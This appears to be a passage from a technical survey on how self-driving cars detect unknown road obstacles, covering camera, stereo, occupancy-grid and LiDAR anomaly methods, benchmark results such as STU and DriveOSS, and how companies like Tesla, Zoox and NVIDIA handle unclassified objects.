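SAM was trained on more than a billion outlines in 11 million images. On an empty road, it may outline shadows, lane markings, manhole covers and patches of fresh asphalt. These outlines can all be correct even though none of them marks an obstacle. If SAM returns 200 regions of ordinary road and a filter for obstacles misjudges 1% of them, the car gets two false obstacles per image.

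One way to filter the regions is to compare each with stored examples of road and obstacles, as Shoeb and colleagues do. They also tried two statistical models of the same examples, a mixture of bell curves and a normalizing flow, which is a neural network that estimates probability density. On RoadObstacle21, the component F1 was 78.4% with the stored examples, 76.9% with the mixture and 62.7% with the flow. The flow had separated the training examples best, but this did not carry over to new roads. UGainS reverses the order. An anomaly segmentation network first marks suspicious places, and SAM then outlines the objects there. This leaves fewer regions to judge, but SAM cannot recover an object that the first network missed.

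Another way is to check whether a region stands out from the road in depth. Varghese and colleagues apply these filters to the anomaly scores from SAM 2:

1. Group suspicious road pixels into connected patches.
2. Delete patches smaller than 200 pixels, and large patches that touch the bottom of the image, which usually show the car's own bonnet.
3. Estimate depth from the single image and scale it to a range from 0 to 1.
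4. Compare the median depth of each patch with that of a ring of road around it. Delete the patch if the two differ by less than 0.001.

On the SOS video dataset, deleting small patches raised component F1 from 2.9% to 23.0%, and the depth check raised it to 33.7%. On Lost and Found, the depth check added less than one point.

The size filter can also delete distant obstacles. A box 20 cm wide and high covers fewer than 200 pixels in a full Cityscapes image when it is more than about 32 metres from the car. The depth check can delete flat debris. Varghese and colleagues consider such debris less dangerous than objects that stick up, which is reasonable for cardboard, but a plank with nails in it can burst a tyre.

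### Measuring height with two cameras

A stereo camera measures depth from the *disparity*, the horizontal shift of a point between the left and right images:

disparity = focal length × distance between cameras / distance to the point

The cameras that Pinggera and colleagues used for Lost and Found had a focal length of 2,300 pixels and were 21 cm apart. A point 20 metres away therefore has a disparity of 2,300 × 0.21 / 20 = 24.2 pixels.

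On a flat road, disparity falls steadily from the bottom of the image towards the horizon, because each higher row shows road that is further away. An upright surface has almost the same disparity in every row. At the top edge of an object, its disparity therefore exceeds that of the road that would otherwise be visible there by

difference = focal length × distance between cameras × object height / (distance × camera height)

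With the cameras at an assumed height of 1.2 metres, this gives:

| Object | Height in the image | Disparity difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm high, 20 m away | 5.8 pixels | 1.0 pixels |
| 5 cm high, 42 m away | 2.7 pixels | 0.5 pixels |
| 20 cm high, 100 m away | 4.6 pixels | 0.8 pixels |
| 1 cm high, 20 m away | 1.2 pixels | 0.2 pixels |

*Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* assumes a disparity variance of one pixel, so most of these differences would be too small to distinguish from the noise in a single measurement. Comparing whole patches of the two images reduces the noise, but the stereo method from Lost and Found, which does this, still missed two 5 cm objects at 42 metres. The road estimate matters just as much, because a 5 cm error in the road's height has the same effect as a 5 cm object.

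### Stixels and free space

*Stixels* summarise a stereo image as narrow upright rectangles, each covering part of an obstacle. The version that Pinggera and colleagues tested works in three steps:

1. Compute a disparity for each pixel.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the height of the road ahead.
3. Divide each image column into road and upright segments, choosing the division that best matches the disparities. Rules about order and gravity exclude implausible arrangements.

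The lowest stixel in each column marks the end of *free space*, the road that the car can use before it reaches an obstacle. The later study compared stixels with other methods on Lost and Found:

| Method | Obstacles detected | False stixels per frame | Frames with a false stixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stixels | 17.7% | 41.6 | 60.0% |
| Stereo test on separate patches | 55.4% | 0.57 | 28.0% |
| Neural network | 73.8% | 0.10 | 5.3% |
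| Stereo test and network combined | 82.8% | 0.50 | 24.4% |

Most of the false stixels came from frames where the software had estimated the road's shape incorrectly. The detection rates are generous because an obstacle counted as detected if one stixel matched it. The neural network also had an advantage because it trained partly on Lost and Found, whose training recordings contain 26 of the 35 test objects.

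The stereo test still helped where the network's training fell short. It found a small child on a toy car, which the network had only partly detected because its background class included people and vehicles. On ordinary drives, the combined system raised one false alarm every 2 km, or 50 an hour at 100 km/h, which is far too many for automatic braking.

If a planner requires positive evidence of free road, the software must also report which areas it could not measure. The stereo test gives a result only for patches with enough visible texture, so getting no alarm on smooth asphalt does not prove that the lane is clear.

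### Motion that does not match the scene

Software can also find an object by detecting that it moves differently from its surroundings. The software uses the car's motion and the distance to each point to predict how far that point would shift between two images if it were stationary. It then groups neighbouring points whose actual shift differs from the prediction.

Suppose a dog is 20 metres ahead and appears 200 pixels to the right of the point the car is driving towards. If the car advances one metre and the dog stands still, the dog's image shifts outwards by 200 × 1/19 = 10.5 pixels. If the dog also walks 10 cm to the right, a camera with a focal length of 2,300 pixels records an additional shift of 2,300 × 0.1/19 = 12.1 pixels. This additional shift makes the dog detectable even if the network has never learned the class.

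A stationary mattress shows no such difference. An object moving straight along the car's path can also look like a stationary one at a different distance, unless a separate measurement gives its depth.

Following an unnamed object over time is harder than noticing that it moves. Varghese and colleagues tracked objects by linking patches that overlap from one frame to the next. In the WOS videos of dogs, rolling balls and skateboards, many objects moved too far between frames to overlap. The standard tracking score was slightly below zero, meaning there were more errors than objects to track.

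### Occupancy grids

An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and records which ones are filled. A typical camera-based network produces the grid as follows:

1. Extract features from the images of all the cameras.
2. Use the position and angle of each camera to transfer the features into a three-dimensional grid.
3. Label each cell as empty or as one of several classes of filled space.

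The training labels usually come from LiDAR scans combined over many frames. The planner can ignore the classes and avoid every filled cell above the road.

*RayOcc* (2026) uses a grid 100 metres long and wide and 8 metres high, with 640,000 cells measuring 50 cm on each side. Each cell has one of 16 known classes, "empty" or "unknown". One of its two scores ignores the classes:

IoU = filled cells found / (filled cells found + cells wrongly marked filled + filled cells missed)

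Small obstacles barely affect this score, because roads, buildings and vegetation fill far more cells than lost cargo does. A box measuring 20 cm on each side takes up only 6.4% of one cell. The road surface also counts as filled, so marking a cell as filled does not show that the box was detected if the cell also contains road.

Recent tests on driving data measure different parts of the problem:

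- **A class for other objects.** The Occ3D-Waymo benchmark includes a "General Object" class. *ODG* (2025) emphasises its gains over the next best method on named classes: 3.3 points for vehicles, 3.0 for cyclists and 8.9 for pedestrians.
- **Anomaly scores for cells.** *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) inserts artificial objects into two driving datasets and tries to flag them as unknown. Its method ranks a random unknown cell above a random known one 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its AuPRC is 31.8% within a radius of 1.2 metres. *ProOOD* (2026) addresses the same task.
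- **Moving road users without a class.** *Integrating Specialized and Generic Agent Motion Prediction with Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (2026) uses grids that also predict movement. It treats pedestrians and cyclists as unrecognised and measures how much of the space they occupy the grids recover. This is recall, so marking too much space as filled does not lower the score.

Despite the weak anomaly scores, the network may have marked the objects' cells as filled and given them a known class. That would be enough for a planner that only avoids filled space. It is still unclear how reliably these networks mark small, real lost cargo as filled.

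### Flat, distant, overhanging and harmless objects

The methods have different weaknesses, so combining them can help:

| Method | Flat object | Small, distant object | Overhanging object | Stationary object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLN and GOOD | Can find it by appearance | Often miss it | Can box it, but do not measure its height above the road | Can find it |
| SAM 2 with a depth check | May delete it | May delete it | May miss it if it appears outside the road area | Can find it |
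| Stereo and stixels | Miss it | Miss it when the disparity difference is too small | May confuse it with an object standing on the road | Can find it |
| Motion | Misses it unless it moves | Misses small movements | Finds it only if it moves | Misses it |
| Occupancy grid | May merge it with the road | May lose it within a large cell | Can represent the gap below it | Can find it |

Height matters when a load overhangs the road. A pole sticking out behind a lorry may leave the road below it visible, so a free-space mask can mark that road as clear even though the pole would hit a following car's windscreen. A three-dimensional grid can mark the space the pole occupies as filled and the space below it as empty. A top-down grid without height must mark the whole column as either blocked or free.

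None of these methods can tell from shape alone that an object is harmless. A plastic bag 30 cm high can have the same outline and disparity as a concrete block, and both can fill the same cell. Braking hard for the bag on a motorway risks a rear-end collision. Teaching the network a "plastic bag" class could prevent some of this braking, but mistaking a block for a bag would be more dangerous than stopping unnecessarily.

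## Finding unknown objects in LiDAR point clouds

A LiDAR scanner measures the position of every point it hits, so the software doesn't have to estimate depth from images. But distant objects return very few points, which show that something is there but not what it is.

### What distance does to a point cloud

The scanner on the STU vehicle spreads 128 beams over 45 degrees, so neighbouring beams are about 0.35 degrees apart. If the measurements along each beam have the same spacing, the number of points on an upright surface is roughly

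points = area / (distance × 0.0061)²

where 0.0061 is the spacing in radians. Doubling the distance therefore leaves a quarter of the points. Suppose the mattress from the earlier example lies across the lane and presents a front 2 metres wide and 20 cm high:

| Distance | Gap between beams | Average points on the mattress's front |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6 cm | 106 |
| 20 m | 12 cm | 27 |
| 50 m | 31 cm | 4 |
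| 100 m | 61 cm | 1 |

At 50 metres, the gap between beams is larger than the height of the mattress, so in about one scan in three, no beam hits the front. In the others, a single beam leaves a row of six or seven points. Rain makes detection harder, and Yan and colleagues found visibly fewer returns from the road surface in their rainy scenes.

### Why a cluster of points is not enough

The simplest way to find objects is to delete the ground and group the remaining points. *Learning to Optimally Segment Point Clouds* (2019) groups points without using classes, but it needs the background removed first. Nekrasov and colleagues tested Patchwork++, a common program for removing the ground. It worked well at short range, but farther away and on uneven roads it left pieces of ground behind or deleted objects along with the road.

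Grouping also needs a maximum distance between neighbouring points. At 50 metres from the sensor, a limit of 30 cm can split one object into separate rows of points, while a limit of 1 metre can merge a pedestrian with a suitcase. *Lidar Panoptic Segmentation in an Open World* (2024) therefore groups the points at six limits, from about 1.25 metres down to 0.32 metres, and arranges the groups in a tree, with smaller groups under larger ones.

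Even after grouping the points perfectly, the software still has to work out which clusters belong to known classes, since most are cars, people and poles. *ElC-OIS* (2023) uses a closed-set network to label the known objects first and then clusters the unknown ones, because a network that learns what objects look like may overfit to the known ones. This fails when the closed-set network gives an unknown object a known label. In one STU scene, a network labelled a chair on the road as "other-vehicle" with high certainty. Nekrasov and colleagues report that networks commonly label large unknown objects as pedestrians or vehicles.

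### Open-set methods from 2019 to 2022

Wong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to group points into objects whether or not it knew their class. Their method, OSIS, works as follows:

1. Align five successive scans and convert them to a top-down grid.
2. Detect the known objects. For each one, and for known surfaces such as road, predict a *prototype*, which is a typical feature vector μ with a spread σ.
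3. Compare each point's feature vector φ with the prototypes. With F features, the score is −|φ − μ|² / (2σ²) − (F/2) log σ².
4. If no score exceeds a learned constant U, label the point unknown.
5. Cluster the unknown points, using a distance that combines their positions with their features.

In an example with a single feature, a car prototype is at 10 with a spread of 1, and U is −3. A point at 10.5 scores −0.125, which is above U, so it is assigned to the car. A point at 14 scores −8, which is below U, so it is labeled unknown.

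The only known classes for OSIS were vehicles, pedestrians, motorbikes and road. On ordinary drives, it found 71.3% of the annotated unknown objects, with an object counted as found if the IoU was above 50%. On Rare4D, a set with 289 rare objects such as forklifts and horses, it found 66.5%. These figures exclude false alarms, because the annotators had not labelled every object.

Wong and colleagues also tested how much the learned features improve clustering compared with using position alone. They used the true labels to remove all the known points, then clustered the rest. Clustering by position alone recovered 63.9% of the unknown objects, while clustering by both position and features recovered 79.6%.

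OSIS treated every unlabelled training point as unknown, so it learned from real objects outside its classes during training. Nekrasov and colleagues object that what it learned may not carry over to objects absent from the training data. They make the same objection to MLUC, which Jun Cen and colleagues presented in *Open-set 3D Object Detection* (2021). The OSIS and MLUC teams both tested on private data, so others can't repeat their tests.

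Cen and colleagues introduced REAL in 2022 in *Open-world Semantic Segmentation for LiDAR Point Clouds*. According to *PDF* (2024), REAL adds several *redundancy classifiers* to a segmentation network to predict the probability of unknown classes. To train them, it randomly resizes known objects and treats the results as unknown, for example a car shrunk to the size of a suitcase. This is a form of outlier exposure. But the shrunken car still has the shape of a car, so the classifiers may learn to react to unusual sizes more than to unfamiliar shapes.

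The test for this approach on SemanticKITTI, a set of labelled scans that many LiDAR methods train on, is also fairly easy. *Lidar Panoptic Segmentation in an Open World*, which appears to describe REAL under the name OSeg, says the test treats the class "other vehicle" as unknown. Those vehicles have much in common with the known cars and trucks. ULOPS, a more recent method introduced in *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2025), uses evidential learning to find uncertain points and separate them into objects.

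### STU's 70 recordings

STU, published in 2025, is a public test with real debris. Nekrasov and colleagues recorded 70 sequences with unknown objects, 19 for validation and 51 for testing. They recorded two of them on public roads in normal traffic. For the other 68, they placed objects such as buckets, ladders, brooms and stuffed animals on quiet roads. Two spotters watched for traffic, and the car drove at up to 50 km/h. The team checked that none of the objects appeared in the training data, even among things that the annotators had left without a proper class.

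The benchmark's labels cover objects up to 150 metres away, but it scores only points within 50 metres, because the SemanticKITTI labels used in training stop there. It also leaves out objects with fewer than five points. With the half-second delay and dry-road braking assumed earlier, a car can stop within 50 metres only if it is travelling at about 83 km/h or less, so the benchmark does not test detection at the distances a car needs to stop at motorway speeds.

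A typical scan has about 100,000 points, of which a few dozen belong to unknown objects. The team tested five methods from image segmentation on Mask4Former3D, a LiDAR network that predicts whole masks. Besides AP (the AuPRC) and FPR95, the table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a random unknown point scores higher than a random known one:

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | AP | Objects found | Panoptic quality |
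|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three networks | 86.7% | 58.1% | 5.2% | 16.8% | 8.8% |
| Extra class trained on unlabelled objects | 86.0% | 78.6% | 3.9% | 17.6% | 6.9% |
| Maximum logit | 84.5% | 81.5% | 0.95% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| RbA | 66.4% | 100% | 0.81% | 24.0% | 2.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 61.5% | 82.4% | 0.11% | 2.3% | 1.9% |

Maximum logit found the most objects but had the lowest panoptic quality, because it also reported many false ones. The ensemble had the highest AP, whereas on road images an ensemble had done worse than maximum logit. Nekrasov and colleagues explain that each LiDAR network assigns its wrong label with very high confidence, but the label differs between networks.

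Object size matters too. The ensemble's AP was 14.4% on sequences with large objects and 2.5% on those with small ones.

### LIDO's three losses

Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, changed how the network learns its features instead of only scoring its outputs. Their method, LIDO, trains on known classes alone. It adds three losses to ordinary segmentation training:

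- The *prototype loss* makes the features of each class point in the same direction. The prototype of a class is the average feature vector of its correctly labelled points in the previous pass through the data, with more weight on confident ones.
- The *contrastive loss* works on a second set of features. It aligns the mean of each class with that class's prototype and pushes it away from the other classes.
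- The *objectosphere loss* makes these second feature vectors long, with a squared length of at least 5. No unknown objects take part in training, so the method relies on their vectors staying short.

LIDO then computes two anomaly scores per point and averages them:

direction score = (1 − highest cosine similarity to a prototype) × normalized entropy

length score = max(0, 1 − squared length / 5)

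Suppose a point on the mattress has a highest similarity of 0.7, an entropy of 0.8 and a squared length of 2. Its direction score is (1 − 0.7) × 0.8 = 0.24 and its length score is 0.6, so the average is 0.42. This example omits LIDO's rescaling of the direction score. A road point with a squared length of 7 has a length score of zero.

The losses help most when both scores are used. On the STU validation set, the team measured:

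| Added losses | Anomaly score | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Maximum logit | 0.97% | 43.5% |
| Prototype | Cosine distance | 1.9% | 24.8% |
| Prototype and contrastive | Direction | 12.9% | 26.7% |
| All three | Direction | 14.8% | 36.6% |
| All three | Length | 16.7% | 100% |
| All three | Average of both | 27.5% | 34.9% |

AP rose from 0.97% to 27.5%, but FPR95 was lowest with the prototype loss alone. The additional losses moved more unknown points to the top of the ranking but left the hardest ones further down.

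LIDO's AP on the test set was 15.0%, about three times the ensemble's but well below its validation result. The team had compared several length thresholds on the validation set and kept the best one, which may explain part of the gap. The ensemble also did worse on the test set, so the test sequences are probably harder.

LIDO's advantage disappears with distance. On the validation set, its AP was 40.8% within 10 metres and 44.1% from 10 to 20 metres, but 5.5% from 20 to 30 metres and 0.02% from 40 to 50 metres. A car on a dry road can stop within 20 metres only if it is travelling at about 49 km/h or less, so LIDO's good results apply only at city speeds.

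### Synthetic objects in real scans

Mosco and colleagues also built three test sets by inserting computer models of 29 kinds of object, such as sofas, bathtubs and tents, into existing scans:

1. Cover the surface of the model with points and place it on the road. In the harder version, it may also stand on a sidewalk or in a parking area.
2. Project the scan and the object onto a grid with one row per laser beam.
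3. Keep only the nearest point in each cell. This thins the object to what the scanner would have measured and removes the points hidden behind it.
4. Calculate how brightly each point reflects the laser from its material, angle and distance.

These objects appear in the tests but not in LIDO's training. The results depend on the scanner. On 64-beam scans with at most one inserted object each, LIDO's AP was 10.6%, compared with 6.2% for the Mask4Former3D ensemble. With several objects per scan, LIDO reached 9.4% and maximum logit on Mask4Former3D reached 13.8%. On 32-beam scans with at most one object, the ensemble reached 18.3% and LIDO 6.8%, and LIDO's training lowered the score on known classes from 72.8% to 60.6%. The team attributes the weak results on these scans to having too few points to build good prototypes.

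*Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) does use stand-ins for unknown objects in training. Its method, REL, creates them by perturbing points in existing scans, then learns a score from the energy gap between outputs for known and unknown points. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports that REL has an AP of 10.7% and an FPR95 of 11.6% on STU validation. LIDO therefore ranks more unknown points near the top, while REL raises far fewer false alarms when detecting 95% of them.

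### DriveOSS in five conditions

STU contains only clear daytime scenes, and its anomaly sequences have no labels for individual known classes. DriveOSS, from October 2026, has 12,661 frames recorded in clear weather, at night, under cloud, in rain and in snow. Its full labels let researchers measure how rejecting unknown points affects predictions for the rest of the scene.

Yan and colleagues label an object as unknown only if it fits none of the 19 classes and lies on or right beside the drivable surface. Examples are cardboard boxes, shopping carts, ladders and fallen signs. The score excludes bus shelters and benches away from the road. The test set has 3,759 frames with about 308 unknown points each. Clear-weather scenes supply 77% of those points, so the overall scores give little information about performance in snow or at night.

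The table shows LIDO and some of the other combinations of network and anomaly score:

| Network and score | AUROC | FPR95 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | 91.70% | 32.66% | 4.44% |
| P3Former, RbA | 89.80% | 45.94% | 3.53% |
| P3Former, maximum softmax | 26.35% | 99.50% | 0.27% |
| LCPS, entropy | 79.76% | 46.95% | 1.38% |
| LCPS, RbA | 50.65% | 96.24% | 0.37% |
| Mask4Former3D, RbA | 67.91% | 100% | 12.57% |

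No score works well on every network. RbA is close to the best on P3Former but no better than guessing on LCPS. Maximum softmax has an AUROC far below 50% on P3Former, which means the network is usually more confident about unknown points than about known ones.

Mask4Former3D with RbA has the highest AP and the worst possible FPR95. This can happen when a method finds some objects easily and misses others completely. If a tenth of the unknown points ranked above every known point and the rest ranked last, AP would be about 10%, but reaching 95% recall would mean flagging every known point as well. RbA gives a low score wherever a confident known-class mask covers an object, which may explain the missed objects.

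### How a high AUROC can give a useless label map

To produce labels, Yan and colleagues set each method's threshold on the validation set so that it caught 95% of the unknown points. They applied this threshold to the test set and relabelled every point that scored above it as unknown. LIDO's score on the known classes fell from 40.99% to 22.98%. The IoU of its unknown label was 1.07%, and no other method did better.

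An AUROC of 91.70% means, on average, 8.3% of the known points score higher than an unknown one. If a frame has 80,000 scored known points, about 6,600 of them score higher than a typical unknown point, and the frame has only 308 unknown points.

At 95% recall, the method finds 293 of the 308. With LIDO's FPR95 of 32.66%, it also flags about 26,100 known points:

IoU of the unknown label = 293 / (308 + 26,100) = 1.1%

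This nearly matches the reported result. About 99 in 100 points labelled unknown belong to road, buildings, cars or other known things, and a third of all known points lose their correct label. FPR95 would have to fall to about 0.37% for even half the flagged points to be correct.

Carrying the threshold over to new scenes is not the main cause of LIDO's low IoU for the unknown label. On the validation set, where the team chose the threshold, the IoU was even lower, at 0.31%. Those frames have only about 86 unknown points each, so the same rate of false alarms lowers the IoU more. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but LIDO's AP of 4.44% means that its precision averages only about 4% over all levels of recall.

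### Adding cameras

A camera can record many pixels on an object that returns only a few laser points. In a control experiment on STU, Nekrasov and colleagues ran image-only methods on front-camera images and scored them on the LiDAR points within the camera's view. The image methods reached an AP of 26.6% to 37.1%, compared with 6.9% for the LiDAR ensemble, which was scored on the full surroundings. Their FPR95 was at least 62%, partly because Cityscapes leaves parking areas and the backs of traffic signs unlabelled, while SemanticKITTI counts them as known.

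Fusing camera images with LiDAR in one network has given mixed results. Yan and colleagues tested LCPS and Mask4Former3D with and without images from the front camera. Images raised Mask4Former3D's known-class score by 13.5 points on ordinary scenes but lowered it by 2.7 points on scenes with unknown objects, where AUROC also fell for all five anomaly scores, by up to 23.5 points. For LCPS, images raised AUROC from 46.1% to 74.6% with maximum logit but slightly lowered it with maximum softmax and entropy. Features that help a network recognise known classes can evidently make unknown objects harder to separate from known ones. A single front camera also can't show objects beside or behind the car.

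ReinSeg, from November 2026, uses all eight STU cameras and limits how much they can change the LiDAR features:

1. A version of LIDO's network computes 96 features for each point, then averages them in a top-down grid with cells 25 cm wide.
2. An image network divides each camera image into 112 regions and describes each region with a feature vector.
3. Each occupied cell retrieves a weighted mix of the image regions that best match its LiDAR features. The network does not need to know where the cameras point.
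4. A small network uses this mix to correct the LiDAR features of each point. The correction can be at most 10% of the original vector's length.
5. LIDO's scoring formula, which stays fixed, computes the anomaly score.

On STU validation, ReinSeg raised AP from LIDO's 27.5% to 35.7% and cut FPR95 from 34.9% to 10.6%. Much of this improvement does not come from the cameras:

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
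|---|---|---|
| LIDO | 27.5% | 34.9% |
| LIDO adapted to STU's training scans, no images | 30.0% | 12.9% |
| With the added correction layers, no images | 33.0% | 11.6% |
| With learned constants in place of images | 33.5% | 10.7% |
| ReinSeg | 35.7% | 10.6% |
| ReinSeg without the 10% limit | 18.4% | 77.8% |

Adapting LIDO to scans from the same vehicle accounts for about 90% of the drop in FPR95. Using the actual images instead of the learned constants raises AP by about 2 points and barely improves FPR95. When Zhang and colleagues supplied images from another part of the same drive, at least 25 metres away, AP fell only from 35.7% to 35.0%. The cameras may therefore contribute mostly general information about the surroundings rather than a view of the object itself, although Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to visual evidence from the particular scene.

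Without the limit on corrections, ReinSeg does much worse than LIDO. The limit also protects against camera failure, as ReinSeg's AP stayed at least 6 points above LIDO's with every camera image blacked out. ReinSeg takes 46 milliseconds per scan on a desktop graphics card, fast enough for STU's ten scans per second.

False alarms are still far too frequent for use in a vehicle. At 95% recall, ReinSeg wrongly flags 20.55 million known points as unknown across the 1,960 validation scans, compared with 67.54 million for LIDO. That is about 10,500 false points and 42 correct ones per scan, and nearly all the false points are on the road surface.

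## What production driving systems do with unclassified objects

The STU tests produced so many false alarms that a car braking for each one would hardly move. Tesla, Zoox, Huawei and NVIDIA describe driving software that instead looks for anything solid in the car's path, whatever its class.

### Tesla's occupancy networks

In the *CVPR'22 WAD Keynote*, a talk at a workshop on autonomous driving, Elluswamy (2022) explained how Tesla's Autopilot team arrived at this approach. The team started by labelling each image pixel as drivable or not. The planner needs three-dimensional positions, however, and when the labels were converted to 3D, a few pixels near the horizon could greatly change the result. When the team predicted a depth for every pixel, distant walls came out wavy and few points fell on anything near the horizon.

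Tesla's solution was an *occupancy network*, which produces an occupancy grid from eight cameras and predicts how the contents of each cell are moving. It runs in 10 milliseconds on the car's computer.

At first, the occupancy network covered only stationary things such as walls and trees, while a separate network detected moving objects. This division failed on a pickup truck that looked like a fence. The second network recognised the truck on the motorway but stopped classifying it as a moving object after it had stood at a traffic light for several minutes. Tesla then extended the occupancy network to everything that takes up space. Elluswamy gave other examples that are hard to classify, such as mannequins and a crouching person who looks like a pile of rubbish from a distance, and called classifying them all correctly "an impossible fight".

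In the *CVPR'23 WAD Keynote*, Elluswamy (2023) described occupancy as one of the more important parts of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which about 400,000 vehicles had at the time. Elluswamy also noted that occupancy alone does not identify the material filling a space, which is a limitation because a car can drive through some materials, such as flying paper and smoke. The talk included video clips of the network, one of which showed a bin flying into the road, but gave no detection rate or false alarm rate for the network.

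### Zoox's second perception system

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, uses a separate collision checker to examine each path that the main software plans (Zoox, 2026). The checker uses its own perception and can intervene if the path is unsafe. Zoox published its safety case framework in August 2026, the week it began charging passengers in Las Vegas (Axios, *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, 2026).

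A Zoox patent shows how such a checker can work without classes. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Perception System*, describe these steps:

1. Mark out a corridor along the planned path, based on the vehicle's size and speed.
2. Sort the sensor data in the corridor into "ground" and "object". A curve fitted to the height of the road helps to keep a slope from counting as an object.
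3. Find the nearest object and the farthest visible ground.
4. Compare both distances with a threshold, such as the distance the vehicle needs to stop.
5. If either distance is shorter than the threshold, reject the path and stop or plan a new one.

At 50 km/h, with the half-second delay and dry-road braking assumed earlier, the stopping distance is about 21 metres. The checker would therefore reject a path with a mattress 18 metres ahead. It would also reject an apparently empty lane if the sensors had detected ground only as far as 15 metres, because the second test requires positive evidence of free road.

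A patent does not prove that a company uses the design. The simplest version in the patent has no neural network, but Zoox's current collision avoidance system combines geometric algorithms with deep learning and runs in parallel with the main software, according to the company's job advertisement *Manager, Perception Algorithms*.

The framework sets targets for the whole system in miles per collision, injury and death. The Next Web (2026) notes that it does not give the fleet's current figures. The framework also has no separate detection or false alarm rate for unclassified objects.

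### General obstacle detection at Huawei and NVIDIA

Conventional emergency braking reacts only to a list of approved object types. 42HOW's article on the Chinese car brand Avatr, *Will Avatr's Updated GAEB Outperform Traditional AEB Systems?*, calls this list a "whitelist" and says such systems ignore fallen trees, overturned vehicles and rolling rocks. It describes the market in 2023 and presents Huawei's General Obstacle Detection (GOD) network as the way to recognise objects outside the list.

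The network combines cameras, radar and LiDAR, according to Fierce Wireless' *New Huawei technology keeps drivers safe*, an undated article sponsored by Huawei. The article lists crates, fallen rocks and overturned vehicles among the irregular obstacles that the network can identify without having seen them before. This is a marketing claim, not a test result. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), several of whom worked at Huawei's research lab or its car division, found in *CODA* that most existing detectors could not detect uncommon road objects.

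NVIDIA supplies computers and software to carmakers. Its *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report*, published after the March 2025 launch of its Halos safety system, lists separate modules for obstacles and drivable space. The software tracks objects over several frames and combines cameras, radar, LiDAR and ultrasonic sensors. The report gives no detection rates for these modules.

NVIDIA's *Near-Range Obstacle Perception with Early Grid Fusion* describes a class-free method for parking in more detail. Its network combines cameras with ultrasonic sensors and estimates the height of the surroundings in a grid of 4 cm squares. A 20 cm box covers about 25 of these squares, but would fill only a small part of one 50 cm cell in RayOcc. The height lets the planner distinguish a kerb the car can clear from a pole it must avoid. The method works only close to the car, so it does not help with lost cargo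 on a motorway.

### Remote help and the search for rare cases

A robotaxi that has stopped for something unusual may need a person to decide what to do next. A Zoox vehicle sends a request to remote staff, who can suggest or approve another route but do not steer. The vehicle remains responsible for every driving decision. This help can free a car stopped behind a mattress, but it is much less useful for avoiding the mattress in the first place, because the car has to detect a problem before it can request help, and at 50 km/h it travels 14 metres every second.

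Companies also search their recordings for rare events. Zoox replays logged drives through new software and uses machine learning to select unusual and dangerous moments. It also uses closed courses to stage scenes that are difficult for perception, because these scenes seldom appear in the logs and are hard to simulate accurately.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Waymo's figures on how rare such events are. Waymo used rules and a multimodal language model to search 6.39 million miles of driving logs and select 6,888 miles. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. The rules relied on labels from Waymo's own detection and tracking software, so the search could miss an object that the software had missed. Waymo partly compensated by having its Gemini model search the database for particular unusual objects.

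Another Waymo publication, *Motion Inspired Unsupervised Perception and Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, calls a fixed list of classes "insufficient" for driving and describes training a detector, without human labels, on objects found by their movement. The segmentation labels in Waymo's public dataset include "Other Vehicle" and "Undefined". These are research and data releases, so they do not establish how the software in Waymo's robotaxis handles unclassified objects.

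### Why developers prefer a generic obstacle channel

A generic channel gives the planner an object's size and movement even when classification fails. Elluswamy showed an unusual vehicle that Tesla's moving-object network could not classify. The occupancy network still estimated its speed and the space it filled, including parts that would have stuck out of a simple box.

Training is also easier because it does not need stand-ins for unknown objects. Tesla reconstructs scenes in 3D from videos that several cars record at the same place. A mattress in such a scene appears as occupied space even if no one has labeled it.

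False alarms are another reason. Gasperini (2023) notes that a single region flagged as unknown could alert the planner and stop the car. Needless stops are themselves dangerous. In 2025 Zoox recalled software that had "braked unnecessarily hard", in the company's words as quoted by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. A geometric check should be less likely than an anomaly score to react to fresh snow or new asphalt, but it can miss hazards that are not solid, such as the heavy smoke described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

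A second channel can catch obstacles that the first one misses. Suppose the main software misses 2% of obstacles and an independent checker misses 5%. If their errors are unrelated, both miss the same obstacle only 0.1% of the time. But if either channel can brake, their false alarms add up, so two channels that each cause one needless stop per 10,000 km would together cause about two. Their errors are also more likely to be related if both use the same cameras, since glare can blind both. Using LiDAR or radar for one channel reduces this risk, but camera-only systems don't have that option.

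Production systems also have limited computing power. The Zoox job advertisement mentions "tight compute resource constraints", and the system in the patent reduces computation by processing only the data in the corridor. SAFe takes several seconds per image, so it would not fit within such limits.

*Real-Time Category-Based and General Obstacle Detection for Autonomous Driving* notes that general obstacle detection in image columns covers all upright obstacles but does not separate them into objects or predict their motion, so the paper's network also detects known classes. A patent, *Systems and methods for detecting actors with respect to an autonomous vehicle*, divides the work the same way, with a primary system for classified objects and a secondary one that clusters sensor points into "unclassified objects".

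### Published rejection methods in production cars

In the documents described here, no company names a published anomaly segmentation or open-world detection method as part of a production vehicle. Some vehicles could still use one, because companies rarely disclose the networks they run.

The closest link is a patent, *Systems and Methods for Identifying Unknown Instances*, which covers a network with one branch that scores LiDAR points against known classes and another that groups points without using classes. Its claims include controlling a vehicle based on both known and unknown objects. The network closely matches OSIS, the method Wong and colleagues developed at Uber. The patent does not show that any vehicle ever ran the method.

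NVIDIA's safety report presents anomaly detection as research. The company "is exploring" whether models that predict how a scene will develop can assess the risk of perception failures. Such a model would be more useful to a planner than one that only flags unfamiliar pixels, because it would help the car decide which anomalies require a safe stop and which it can ignore.
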